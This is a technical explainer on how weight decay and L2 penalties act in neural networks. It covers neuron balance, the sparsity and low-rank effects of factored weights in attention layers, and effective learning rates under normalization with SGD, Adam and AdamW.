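The difference D = ‖w‖₂² − a² keeps its starting value throughout training. (If the neuron has a bias, D also includes b².) *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this for every hidden neuron in networks with ReLU or linear activations, and concludes that layers which start with small weights stay nearly balanced. The example neuron starts with D = 25 − 0.04 = 24.96, so gradient flow cannot bring the length of its incoming weights below about 5, whatever the data.

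In the forum post *PSA*, Lucius Bushnaq calls conserved quantities of this kind "mostly boring", because networks that differ only in D behave in the same way. That is right about the function, but D matters a great deal for the penalty. With s = |a|·‖w‖₂ for the strength, a little algebra gives

½·(‖w‖₂² + a²) = √(s² + D²/4).

For the example neuron this is √(1 + 12.48²) = 12.52. Doubling its strength while D stays fixed raises the penalty by only 0.12, compared with 1 for a balanced neuron. When D is much larger than s, the penalty is roughly |D|/2 + s²/|D|, so it grows with the square of the strength, as in ridge regression. The lasso-like effect appears only as the neuron approaches balance.

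Weight decay does bring neurons into balance. It adds −λw and −λa to the two rates of change, and the derivation then gives dD/dt = −2λD, so that

D(t) = D(0)·e^(−2λt),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Balance can take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, D halves about every 35,000 steps, and with λ = 0.005 about every 700. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), which treats gradient descent with momentum as continuous motion with friction, also finds that weight decay supplies the only restoring force along such directions.

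The finite steps of real training also change D. Each step of plain gradient descent adds η²·(‖∂L/∂w‖² − (∂L/∂a)²) to D. In the earlier example, where a step raises the neuron's output from 1.4 to 1.89, D falls from 24.96 to about 24.955. The large incoming weights make the loss steeper in the outgoing weight, so the outgoing weight grows faster.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula for the difference between the squared norms of two successive layers that accounts for both weight decay and finite steps. The formula almost perfectly predicted the differences measured in VGG-16, an image classifier, without normalization layers. With strong weight decay, the differences fell exponentially towards zero.

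The noise from sampling random batches of training examples also affects the balance. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that with one incoming and one outgoing weight, this noise makes D decay to zero even without weight decay. D decays faster with a higher learning rate or smaller batches. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, however, the two layers were only approximately balanced after training. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) explains that weight decay always shrinks a conserved quantity of this kind, whereas noise can also make it grow.

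These laws are less reliable for networks trained with Adam, whose steps are not proportional to the slopes. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (*Transformative or Conservative?*, 2025) studied a simplified Adam that moves every weight by the same amount in its downhill direction. In numerical tests on two-layer linear networks and attention layers (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions), they found no conserved quantity except in the trivial case of one weight on each side.

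Yang and colleagues penalize the strengths directly, so they don't have to wait for the weights to balance during training. Their algorithm, PathProx, keeps each neuron's incoming weights at length 1. After each gradient step, it shortens the outgoing weights by a fixed amount, or sets them to zero if they are shorter than that. The same functions minimize this penalized loss and the loss with weight decay, but PathProx reaches sparse ones much faster. They observe that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces sparse networks, even though sparse minimizers exist. A trained network with few inactive neurons is therefore not evidence against the balance theorem.

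### Is weight decay ineffective in these networks?

Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that it is. For a network with L layers of weights, they calculate the lowest penalty that rescaling whole layers against each other can reach. With the factor ½ used here, it is

(L/2)·(S₁·S₂·…·S_L)^(1/L).

Doubling all the weights in one layer multiplies this by 2^(2/L), which is 2 for two layers, about 1.15 for ten and 1.03 for fifty. (The paper gives half this exponent, which is correct for the square root of the penalty.) The paper concludes that a deep network can become more complex with almost no increase in the penalty, and so overfit.

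They are right that the raw penalty is a poor measure of the function, but they understate the problem because they rescale only whole layers. The two-neuron network 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) has a penalty of 15.02 as written. Rescaling whole layers lowers it to 10.2, and rescaling each neuron separately lowers it to 3.

But "ineffective" goes too far, because their own formula shows that the penalty still restricts the function. The lowest penalty that rescaling can reach is positive unless some layer is entirely zero, and it grows when the function's outputs grow. The growth factor approaches 1 with depth largely because the total includes more layers. Training minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the absolute increase matters, and it does not vanish with depth. If every layer has a sum of squares of n², doubling one layer's weights adds n² to the lowest penalty in a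 two-layer network, 0.74n² in a ten-layer one, and never less than 0.69n².

Liu, Cui and Chan propose a replacement with two terms: the product S₁·S₂·…·S_L, and an L1 penalty on each layer's weights after dividing them by the layer's norm. The product also determines the lowest weight-decay penalty in their formula, so the first term restricts the same quantity as weight decay but rises more steeply.

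In their experiments, the new penalty raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 96.98% to 97.66% in a fully connected network. The gain was smaller for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where accuracy rose from 90.72% to 91.06%. Robustness sometimes improved more. In a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under one deliberate attack on the images rose from 14.5% to 23.6%. These results suggest the new penalty can work better than weight decay. They don't show that weight decay has no effect, because the experiments compared the new penalty with weight decay and another regularization method, but not with training without a penalty.

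### Newer results on sparsity

Recent work studies when the minimizer is unique or has as few neurons as possible. Najaf and Ongie (2025), in *Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations*, study networks that compute an image's brightness at any point from its coordinates. They replace ‖w‖₂ in the L2 penalty with other functions that double when w doubles, and minimizing over rescalings again gives a weighted L1 penalty on the outgoing weights. They prove that if a single hidden neuron can produce the image, then with a suitable function and enough low-frequency measurements, that image is the unique minimizer. Under more restrictive assumptions, the result extends to images that need several neurons.

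*Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) studies a penalty that raises each neuron's strength to a power p between 0 and 1 before adding them up. It considers networks with one hidden layer that fit N data points exactly. With one input, every minimizer needs at most N − 2 neurons, whereas p = 1, which corresponds to the lowest L2 penalty, also allows minimizers with arbitrarily many. If p is small enough for the data, the minimizer has the fewest neurons of any exact fit. For some datasets, including the four points above, any p below 1 is small enough. The minimizer for those four points is the single neuron ReLU(x − 1.5). The minimizers for p below 1 also have the smallest possible total change of slope, so sparsity does not require huge weights.

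With one input and unpenalized biases, the lowest value of the ordinary L1 penalty is 2·(√s₁ + √s₂ + …), which is twice Nakhleh and Nowak's penalty with p = ½. Their limit of N − 2 neurons therefore also applies to the L1 penalty, provided that the network includes their unpenalized straight-line term. With several inputs the two penalties differ, because theirs raises each product of an incoming and an outgoing weight to the power p separately. Their penalty therefore also favours neurons with few nonzero incoming weights, and for small enough p it minimizes the number of nonzero incoming weights and biases in the active neurons.

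Nakhleh and Nowak tested penalties with p = 0.4, 0.7 and 1 on two synthetic datasets, against baselines of Adam without a penalty and Adam with weight decay. Networks trained with the three penalties became much sparser much earlier in training than the two baselines. The network with p = 0.4 was the sparsest, and on the one-input dataset it found the sparsest possible fit.

The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and one output, and it gives no efficient way to compute how small p must be. Training may also miss the global minima that the theory describes, because for any p below 1, a neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero, as it does under the L1 penalty.

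## When is a penalty on separate factors a penalty on their product?

Rescaling works on a ReLU neuron because its incoming and outgoing weights multiply each other. We can do the same in a linear model by writing each coefficient as a product of two trainable numbers, β = u·v. The model represents the same functions as before, but u and v are not identifiable, since doubling u and halving v leaves β unchanged. For a given β, the L2 penalty ½·(u² + v²) is lowest when |u| = |v| = √|β|, where it equals |β|.

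An L2 penalty on the factors is therefore an L1 penalty on the coefficient. For the four examples that 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ fits exactly, ridge regression with λ = 4 gave coefficients of 1.5 and 0.25. If we put the same penalty on the factors instead, the best coefficients are 2 and 0, the lasso solution.

*Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016), by Peter Hoff, uses this equivalence to compute the lasso. Finding the best u with v fixed is a ridge regression, and so is finding the best v with u fixed, so the algorithm alternates between the two. Hoff proves that every local minimum of the factored problem gives a lasso solution.

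### The rule for D factors

Now let a coefficient be a product of D factors, p = u₁·u₂·…·u_D. The average of D nonnegative numbers is never smaller than the D-th root of their product. Applied to the squared factors, this gives

(u₁² + … + u_D²)/D ≥ (u₁²·…·u_D²)^(1/D) = |p|^(2/D).

The two sides are equal when all the factors have the same size, so the smallest sum of squares is

D·|p|^(2/D).

The table compares two pairs of coefficients, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

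| Factors per coefficient | Smallest sum of squares for (1, 0) | For (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 |

A plain L2 penalty is smaller when the total is spread over both coefficients. With two factors per coefficient, the spread and sparse pairs have the same penalty, and with more than two, the sparse pair has the smaller penalty. As D grows, |p|^(2/D) approaches 1 for every nonzero p, so the penalty approaches a count of the nonzero coefficients.

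With four factors whose product is p, the lowest L2 penalty (half the sum of squares) is 2√|p|. This equals the lowest L1 penalty for a one-input ReLU neuron of strength |p|, so the thresholds for that neuron also apply here.

### Singular values and low rank

A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions, so it multiplies its input by a single matrix, A = W_L·…·W₂·W₁. Any matrix acts as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are the singular values s₁, s₂, …, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the matrix has low rank, its output depends on only a few directions of the input.

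The singular values take the place of p. The smallest sum of squared weights that gives A is

L·(s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …),

a result that Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, credit to Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021). A network reaches this minimum when every layer carries the L-th root of each singular value. The sum in brackets is a power of a Schatten norm, a norm computed from a matrix's singular values. With two layers it is the nuclear norm, the plain sum of the singular values. Ongie and Parhi note that with more than two layers the penalty is no longer convex, so it can create several separate local minima.

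The previous table also applies to matrices with singular values (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so depth favours the rank-one matrix. But a low-rank matrix can still have many connections. A 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 0.5 has singular values 1 and 0, so it has the same penalty as a matrix with a single entry of 1 and three zeros.

Not every factorization makes coefficients sparse. In a fully connected linear network with one output, A is a single row of coefficients, and its only singular value is the length of that row. With two layers, the smallest sum of squares is 2 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty favours spreading them out. An L1 penalty on the coefficients requires separate factors for each coefficient.

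In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) derive the result of training a simple two-layer network with squared error. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, an L2 penalty of strength λ lowers each singular value s of the unpenalized solution to max(s − λ, 0), which is the lasso's soft-threshold rule. A single matrix with the same penalty would have singular values s/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, singular values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0 in the factored network, but 0.67, 0.4 and 0.13 in the single matrix, whose rank does not fall.

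### Width, balance and the optimizer

A network cannot represent a map of rank r if any hidden layer has fewer than r neurons. Wang and Jacot therefore assume that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. For a product of two matrices with a narrower layer between them, Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the local minima of the L2-penalized loss match those of the nuclear-norm-penalized loss restricted to matrices whose rank is at most the layer's width.

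The factors must also be balanced, which for a product ABᵀ means that AᵀA = BᵀB. Under gradient flow with an L2 penalty, AᵀA − BᵀB decays as e^(−2λt), just as the imbalance of a ReLU neuron does. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the gap between the L2 penalty and the nuclear norm also vanishes exponentially if the weights stay bounded. The L2 penalty can therefore start pushing the product towards low rank well before training converges.

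With three or more factors, training can get stuck. When all the factors are tiny, their squares are much larger than their product, so shrinking them further reduces the penalty more than it raises the loss. Zero is therefore a local minimum whatever the data. Wang and Jacot study matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries, and describe local minima of several ranks. They prove that if the penalty and learning rate are small enough, stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from randomly chosen data, can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but not back.

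In one of Wang and Jacot's experiments, a three-layer network with hidden layers of 100 neurons jumped down to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Copies that continued from before the jump with a weaker penalty failed to fill in the missing entry, while copies from after the jump succeeded. In another comparison, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did. Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait for a jump can be extremely long.

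The proofs do not fully cover AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, which is Adam with weight decay applied directly to the weights. Kobayashi and colleagues show that it has the same stationary points as an L2 penalty of a different strength, but only under simplifying assumptions. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026), however, cites a theorem that if AdamW converges, it satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the loss subject to a limit on the size of each separate weight. Such a limit on u and v would cap the size of u·v but would not drive small products to zero. Whether weight decay lowers rank under AdamW therefore has to be tested experimentally.

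The equivalence also depends on minimizing over factorizations. A Bayesian analysis treats the L2 penalty as a Gaussian prior on each factor and averages over all factorizations of a product instead of picking the one with the smallest penalty. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds that the resulting prior on the product acts like an L2 penalty on small singular values and like a nuclear norm only on large ones.

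### Attention layers

Transformers contain products of this kind. They represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and attention heads move information between tokens. The amount that token i receives from token j depends on the score

(W_K·xⱼ)·(W_Q·xᵢ) = xⱼᵀ(W_KᵀW_Q)xᵢ,

where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K the key matrix. Only their product affects the scores, so an L2 penalty on the two matrices amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on W_KᵀW_Q. The same holds for the value matrix W_V and the projection matrix P, which determine what information moves and affect the output only through P·W_V.

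The argument fails for queries and keys if the network normalizes them before computing the scores. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) shows that the L2 penalty then acts only on the overall scale of the matrices. The argument is also inexact for models with rotary position encodings, such as Llama 2. These encodings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the scores depend on more than one product.

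Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million weights on the Pile, a large text collection, using AdamW. They varied the weight decay on the attention matrices separately from that on the feed-forward layers. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger decay on the attention matrices greatly reduced the rank of both products, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet showed a similar effect.

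The effect on performance was small. The table gives perplexity on new text, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

| Decay on feed-forward layers | No attention decay | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

The standard errors are 0.01 to 0.03. An attention decay of 0.1 gave the best result in every row, and raising it to 0.25 made the result worse by 0.03 to 0.10. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that some rank reduction helps but too much hurts. But weight decay also changes how fast the weights learn, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rank.

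They also examined the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The query and key matrices were nearly balanced, as were the value and projection matrices, and in each head the L2 penalty almost equalled the nuclear norm of the product. AdamW had thus brought the factors close to the balance that the theory requires. This balance alone does not show that weight decay lowered the model's rank.

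*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker effect at ordinary settings in a later and larger test, on Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In OLMo-2 models with about a billion parameters, the common decay of 0.1 left the attention products at nearly full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-projection product. The theory does not predict this difference. OLMo-2 also normalizes its queries and keys, so the nuclear-norm argument cannot directly explain the fall in its query-key rank. But the difference was even clearer in the Llama-2 models, which have no such normalization. Their value-projection rank stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance.

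Lower rank in the OLMo-2 models went with better performance up to a weight decay of 0.6, before and after further training on specific tasks. Han and colleagues conjecture that a low-rank query-key product may keep a model from fitting noise. Stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made the models' internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier, and either change could explain the gains.

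In one theoretical model, the low-rank preference clearly helps. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single head whose query and key matrices are the same matrix W. The factors are therefore always balanced, and the sum of squares of W exactly equals the nuclear norm of WWᵀ. When the data came from a low-rank attention pattern, training W with an L2 penalty gave better predictions than training the entries of the product directly, even though the direct method can represent more functions. The advantage depends on the true pattern being low-rank, and nobody knows in advance whether that is so for language.

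Factoring a matrix can change which solution training reaches, even without a penalty. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow on separate key and query matrices tends towards a solution with a small nuclear norm, whereas training the combined matrix tends towards one with a small sum of squared entries. People who want low rank can also penalize the nuclear norm of a single matrix directly, as *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) does.

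### Training sparse networks with ordinary gradient descent

An L1 penalty is hard to minimize by gradient descent because its slope jumps at zero. If λ is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.01, and the loss hardly depends on a certain weight, each step moves that weight by 0.001 towards zero. A weight of 0.0004 goes to −0.0006, then back to 0.0004, and keeps alternating between the two. If we write the weight as u·v and apply weight decay to the factors, each step multiplies both factors by 0.999. The product shrinks smoothly towards zero, and we can set it to zero once it falls below a small threshold.

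In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) extend Hoff's result from linear models to any differentiable loss. They prove that the factored problem has the same local minima as the L1-penalized one. On a lasso problem with orthogonal features, their method matched the closed-form solution, while plain gradient descent on the L1 penalty never produced a sparse solution.

They then factored every weight of a ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10, the network kept more than 90% accuracy with one weight in 500 left, compared with about 93% for the full network. At that accuracy, it was five times sparser than the networks produced by any of the methods they compared it with. The extra factors added less than 5% to the time per training step.

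The same trick can remove whole groups of weights, by multiplying each group by one extra trainable number. Ziyin and Wang used this to select genes for cancer diagnosis and similar tasks, with about 300 patients and 40,000 genes per dataset. Two models shared a single multiplier for each gene. The method beat an established gene-selection method on five of six datasets, and both beat a network with an ordinary L1 penalty on all six. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) generalizes the trick to several multipliers per group.

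Kolb, Weber and colleagues split each weight into more than two factors in *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025). The next table gives the compression ratio (the original number of weights divided by the number left) for the sparsest network whose accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the full network's. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights after training, and SynFlow removes weights before training.

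| Method | LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 141 | 466 | 484 | 60 |
| Three factors | 506 | 573 | 440 | 67 |
| Four factors | 486 | 445 | 215 | 13 |
| Magnitude pruning | 156 | 211 | 37 | 60 |
| SynFlow | 141 | 210 | 46 | 24 |

Three factors usually beat two, but in the larger networks the gain was small and four factors did worse. On Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of these tasks, simple magnitude pruning did as well as two factors. Many users would not accept a loss of 5 points.

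Deep factorizations need careful initialization and a suitable learning rate. A product of several small random numbers is usually close to zero, and weights that start there may never move. Kolb and colleagues therefore enlarge the starting factors and exclude extreme values. In one small network with four factors, a high learning rate removed 99.4% of the weights, while a low rate gave the same accuracy but no sparsity.

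These methods make gradient descent minimize the L1 penalty as written, which a ReLU network can still lower by rescaling neurons.

### Symmetries and constrained solutions

Sparse coefficients and low-rank matrices are cases of a more general result. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Leads to Structured Constraint of Learning*, considers losses with a mirror symmetry, meaning that they stay the same when the weights are reflected in some plane or smaller subspace. The product u·v has this symmetry because flipping the signs of both factors leaves it unchanged. The flip moves every point except u = v = 0.

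Formally, let the columns of a matrix O be perpendicular directions of length 1. The loss has the symmetry if it is the same at w and at (I − 2OOᵀ)w. The weights lie on the mirror when Oᵀw = 0, and Ziyin proves that

- gradient descent never leaves the mirror once it is there;
- for any weights off the mirror, a strong enough L2 penalty makes their projection onto the mirror a better solution;
- above some penalty strength, every minimum lies on the mirror, provided that the loss's downward curvature is limited.

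The first result holds because the loss is the same on both sides of the mirror, so at the mirror its slope in the perpendicular direction is zero. The third follows from comparing the loss and the penalty at a distance t from the mirror. Since the loss starts with zero slope, it can fall by at most ½mt² if its downward curvature is at most m. The penalty rises by ½λt², which is more whenever λ exceeds m. For the loss ½(uv − t₀)² with a positive target t₀, the downward curvature along lines through zero is at most t₀. A penalty with λ above t₀ therefore sets both factors to zero, in agreement with the soft-threshold rule.

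Rescaling symmetry leads to zero weights in this way, and the rotation symmetry of matrix products leads to low rank. For permutation symmetry, the mirror is the set of settings where two neurons have identical weights, so a strong L2 penalty can make neurons copies of each other.

The theorem does not show that the weight decay used in practice is strong enough to have these effects, but Ziyin gives some evidence that it can be. In a ResNet-18 trained with weight decay, the neurons in the layer before the output formed blocks with strongly correlated activity. Such blocks were rare without weight decay.

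## Why does an L2 penalty act as a learning rate when layers are normalized?

In a ReLU network or a factored model, shrinking one weight without changing the function requires growing another. Scale-invariant weights can shrink without this compensation, so their penalty can be brought arbitrarily close to zero for any function, but no usable weights make it exactly zero. The penalized loss therefore has no minimum.

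Weight decay still makes a difference in practice. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier with batch normalization, on CIFAR-10. It reached 92.2% accuracy with weight decay and 91.1% without. Weight decay must produce this gain by changing the path that training takes, and van Laarhoven explained how it does so.

### Longer weights turn more slowly

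The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of the slopes of the loss L with respect to the weights w. If L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, then

- w·∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because changing their length doesn't change the loss;
- ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) uses an example with two weights, L(w) = w₁²/(w₁² + w₂²). At w = (3, 4), the gradient is (0.1536, −0.1152). Its dot product with w is 0.4608 − 0.4608 = 0, and its length is 0.192. At w = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a fifth of the length, the gradient is five times as long, 0.96.

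Now write w = r·ŵ, where r is the length of w and ŵ is a vector of length 1 in the same direction. One step of gradient descent gives

w − η∇L(w) = r·(ŵ − (η/r²)·∇L(ŵ)).

The direction therefore moves as if the weights had length 1 and the learning rate were η/‖w‖², the effective learning rate. Longer weights reduce this rate both because their gradient is smaller and because a step of a given size turns a longer vector less. In the example with η = 0.1, one step turns (3, 4) by 0.0038 radian and (0.6, 0.8) by 0.096 radian, 25 times as much.

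The scale of the starting weights matters for the same reason. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that multiplying these weights by C has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by C², and recommends that researchers report both.

Weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate. Van Laarhoven remarks that people expect the opposite from a regularizer, which should make a model more stable.

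### Without decay, learning slows down by itself

Because the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, Pythagoras gives their new length after a step without decay:

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖².

Without the penalty, ‖w‖ can only grow. Its growth rate depends on g, the length of the gradient at ŵ, since ‖∇L(w)‖ = g/‖w‖. If g stays constant, as it roughly does when noise from random batches dominates the gradient, ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²g² per step. Once ‖w‖ is much larger than at the start, the angular step, ηg/‖w‖², is about 1/√(2t) after t steps, whatever the learning rate. That is 0.01 radian after 5,000 steps and 0.001 after 500,000.

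This slowdown can help, since most people lower the learning rate during training anyway. But van Laarhoven warns that it is hard to control and can depend heavily on the first few steps, which makes results harder to reproduce.

### Where decay and gradient steps balance

As before, the penalty is ½λ‖w‖², and its part of each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. van Laarhoven writes the penalty as λ‖w‖² but also uses the factor 1 − ηλ, so λ means the same thing in both sets of formulas. (Taken literally, λ‖w‖² would double the shrinkage and make the angular step below √2 times larger.)

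With decay, the length changes according to

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖².

Decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step, and the gradient adds η²g²/‖w‖². Decay therefore wins when the weights are long, and the gradient wins when they are short. At the length where the two cancel,

η‖∇L(w)‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ).

The left side is the length of the gradient step divided by the length of the weights, which for small steps is the angular step. This ratio depends only on the learning rate and the decay. Defazio (2025) derives it in this form in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*.

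With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common settings for image classifiers, the angular step settles at √0.0001 = 0.01 radian, or about 0.57 degrees. If g = 1, the weights settle at a length of 3.16 and the effective learning rate is 0.01. If g = 4, the length is 6.32 and the effective learning rate is 0.0025, but the angular step is still 0.01. If the steps point in random directions, the direction of the weights has little correlation with an earlier one after a few times 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps.

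Li and colleagues show that the gap between ‖w‖⁴ and its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(4ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps here. In *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove under stated assumptions that both the length and the angular step converge geometrically, and confirm the predictions on standard image-classification and object-detection tasks. When Defazio trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a constant learning rate, the ratio of gradient length to weight length started at a different value in each normalized layer, but soon reached the predicted value in all of them and stayed there.

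The balance breaks down near a perfect fit, where the gradient almost vanishes but decay keeps shrinking the weights. The effective learning rate then rises until a single step moves the weights far from the solution. Li and colleagues saw this in a 32-layer network that they trained on 1,000 images, using all of them in every step. It easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there while weight decay was on. Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, prove a similar result for a simple classification problem. Gradient descent solves it with either batch normalization or weight decay alone, but with both, the error keeps returning to a level of order √(ηλ). Training does not converge, as one would expect when the penalized loss has no minimum.

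### Adam with an L2 penalty, and AdamW

Adam divides the gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the length of its steps hardly depends on ‖w‖. This removes one of the two factors of 1/‖w‖ and leaves an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖. The equilibrium then depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay.

If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient λw by the same running measure, which is proportional to g/‖w‖. Each step then shrinks the weights by a fraction proportional to ηλ‖w‖/g instead of ηλ. The length of the weights settles at a value proportional to ∛(ηg/λ) and the angular step at one proportional to ∛(η²λ/g), so layers with larger gradients turn more slowly.

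AdamW shrinks the weights directly by the fraction ηλ at each step. Their length settles in proportion to √(η/λ). Without momentum, the angular step is √(2ηλ), as under plain gradient descent. Momentum replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones, and Kosson and colleagues calculate that AdamW's usual momentum setting of 0.9 multiplies the angular step by √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.05, the angular step is then about 0.0023 radian. This smaller angle does not mean that the weights learn four times more slowly, because momentum also makes successive steps point in similar directions.

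*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) argues that the derivation holds for any optimizer that shrinks the weights directly, as long as its updates are on average uncorrelated with the weights once the weights' length has settled.

| Optimizer | Effective learning rate at a given length | Equilibrium length is proportional to | Effective learning rate at equilibrium is proportional to | To keep it constant, choose η proportional to |
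|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | η/‖w‖² | (η/λ)^(1/4) | √(ηλ) | 1/λ |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | η/‖w‖ | (η/λ)^(1/3) | ∛(η²λ) | 1/√λ |
| AdamW | η/‖w‖ | (η/λ)^(1/2) | √(ηλ) | 1/λ |

van Laarhoven's paper, which considers Adam only with an L2 penalty, prints different equilibrium rates: √(η/λ) for gradient descent and ∛(η²/λ) for Adam. These are slips. The paper's own equilibrium lengths are those in the table, and dividing η by (η/λ)^(1/4) squared gives √(ηλ). Likewise, dividing η by (η/λ)^(1/3) gives ∛(η²λ). With the printed formulas, stronger decay would slow learning down, contrary to the paper's main argument.

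The paper's experiments also support the corrected formulas. van Laarhoven trained a batch-normalized network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), using many combinations of η and λ. The best learning rate was proportional to 1/λ for gradient descent, with or without momentum, and to 1/√λ for Adam, whereas the printed formulas imply that it should increase with λ. When training had time to converge, the length of the first layer's weights also roughly followed the predicted powers of η/λ.

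Van Laarhoven also rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, so decay could no longer affect their length. The choice of λ then made almost no difference to the test error, except at the largest values. If the penalty had been making the function simpler in some other way, it should still have affected the test error after the rescaling.

### The product of learning rate and decay

At equilibrium under plain gradient descent or AdamW, the angular step depends on η and λ only through their product, which Li and colleagues call the intrinsic learning rate.

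An exact equivalence explains why the product matters so much. Multiply the starting weights by c, multiply η by c² and divide λ by c², so that ηλ stays the same. The next step is then

(1 − ηλ)·cw − c²η·∇L(cw) = c·[(1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)].

The new weights are c times the weights in the original run, and remain so at every later step, so both runs compute the same functions. For example, a run with η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and starting weights of length 1 is equivalent to one with η = 0.4, λ = 0.000125 and starting weights of length 2. Changing η and λ without changing their product is therefore equivalent to changing the starting length, which matters less as the weights approach equilibrium.

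Li and colleagues conjecture that the network's predictions also reach an equilibrium, in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). They tested this on handwritten digits with three schedules, training 500 networks on each. One schedule kept η and λ constant, one started with four times the learning rate η and halved it twice, and one did the same with the weight decay λ. From the epoch when ηλ became equal across the three schedules, their average training and test errors were almost identical.

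Their results also cast doubt on the common belief that good accuracy requires a large initial learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a run that started at 0.001 instead of the usual 0.1 reached the same accuracy, although it took thousands of epochs.

They froze the last layer and the gains and shifts of the normalization layers to make their networks fully scale-invariant. In ordinary networks, training depends on more than the product ηλ. Kosson and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with many pairs of η and λ whose product was always 0.0005, and its accuracy still varied considerably. Weight decay normally leaves out biases and gains, so the size of their steps depends on η alone. The biases and gains hardly learned when η was very low and changed too fast when it was very high. Changing λ thus also changes how fast the weights learn compared with the biases and gains.

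### Weight decay as a growing learning rate

Li and Arora prove that weight decay is exactly equivalent to a learning rate that grows exponentially. Take a run with decay, and divide its weights after t steps by (1 − ηλ)^t, which undoes all the shrinkage so far. These longer weights compute the same function. Substituting them into the update rule shows that they follow gradient descent without decay, at the learning rate

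η·(1 − ηλ)^(−2t−1).

This learning rate grows by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^(−2) per step. One factor of 1/(1 − ηλ) makes up for the gradient shrinking as the weights grow, and the other keeps the update the same size relative to the weights.

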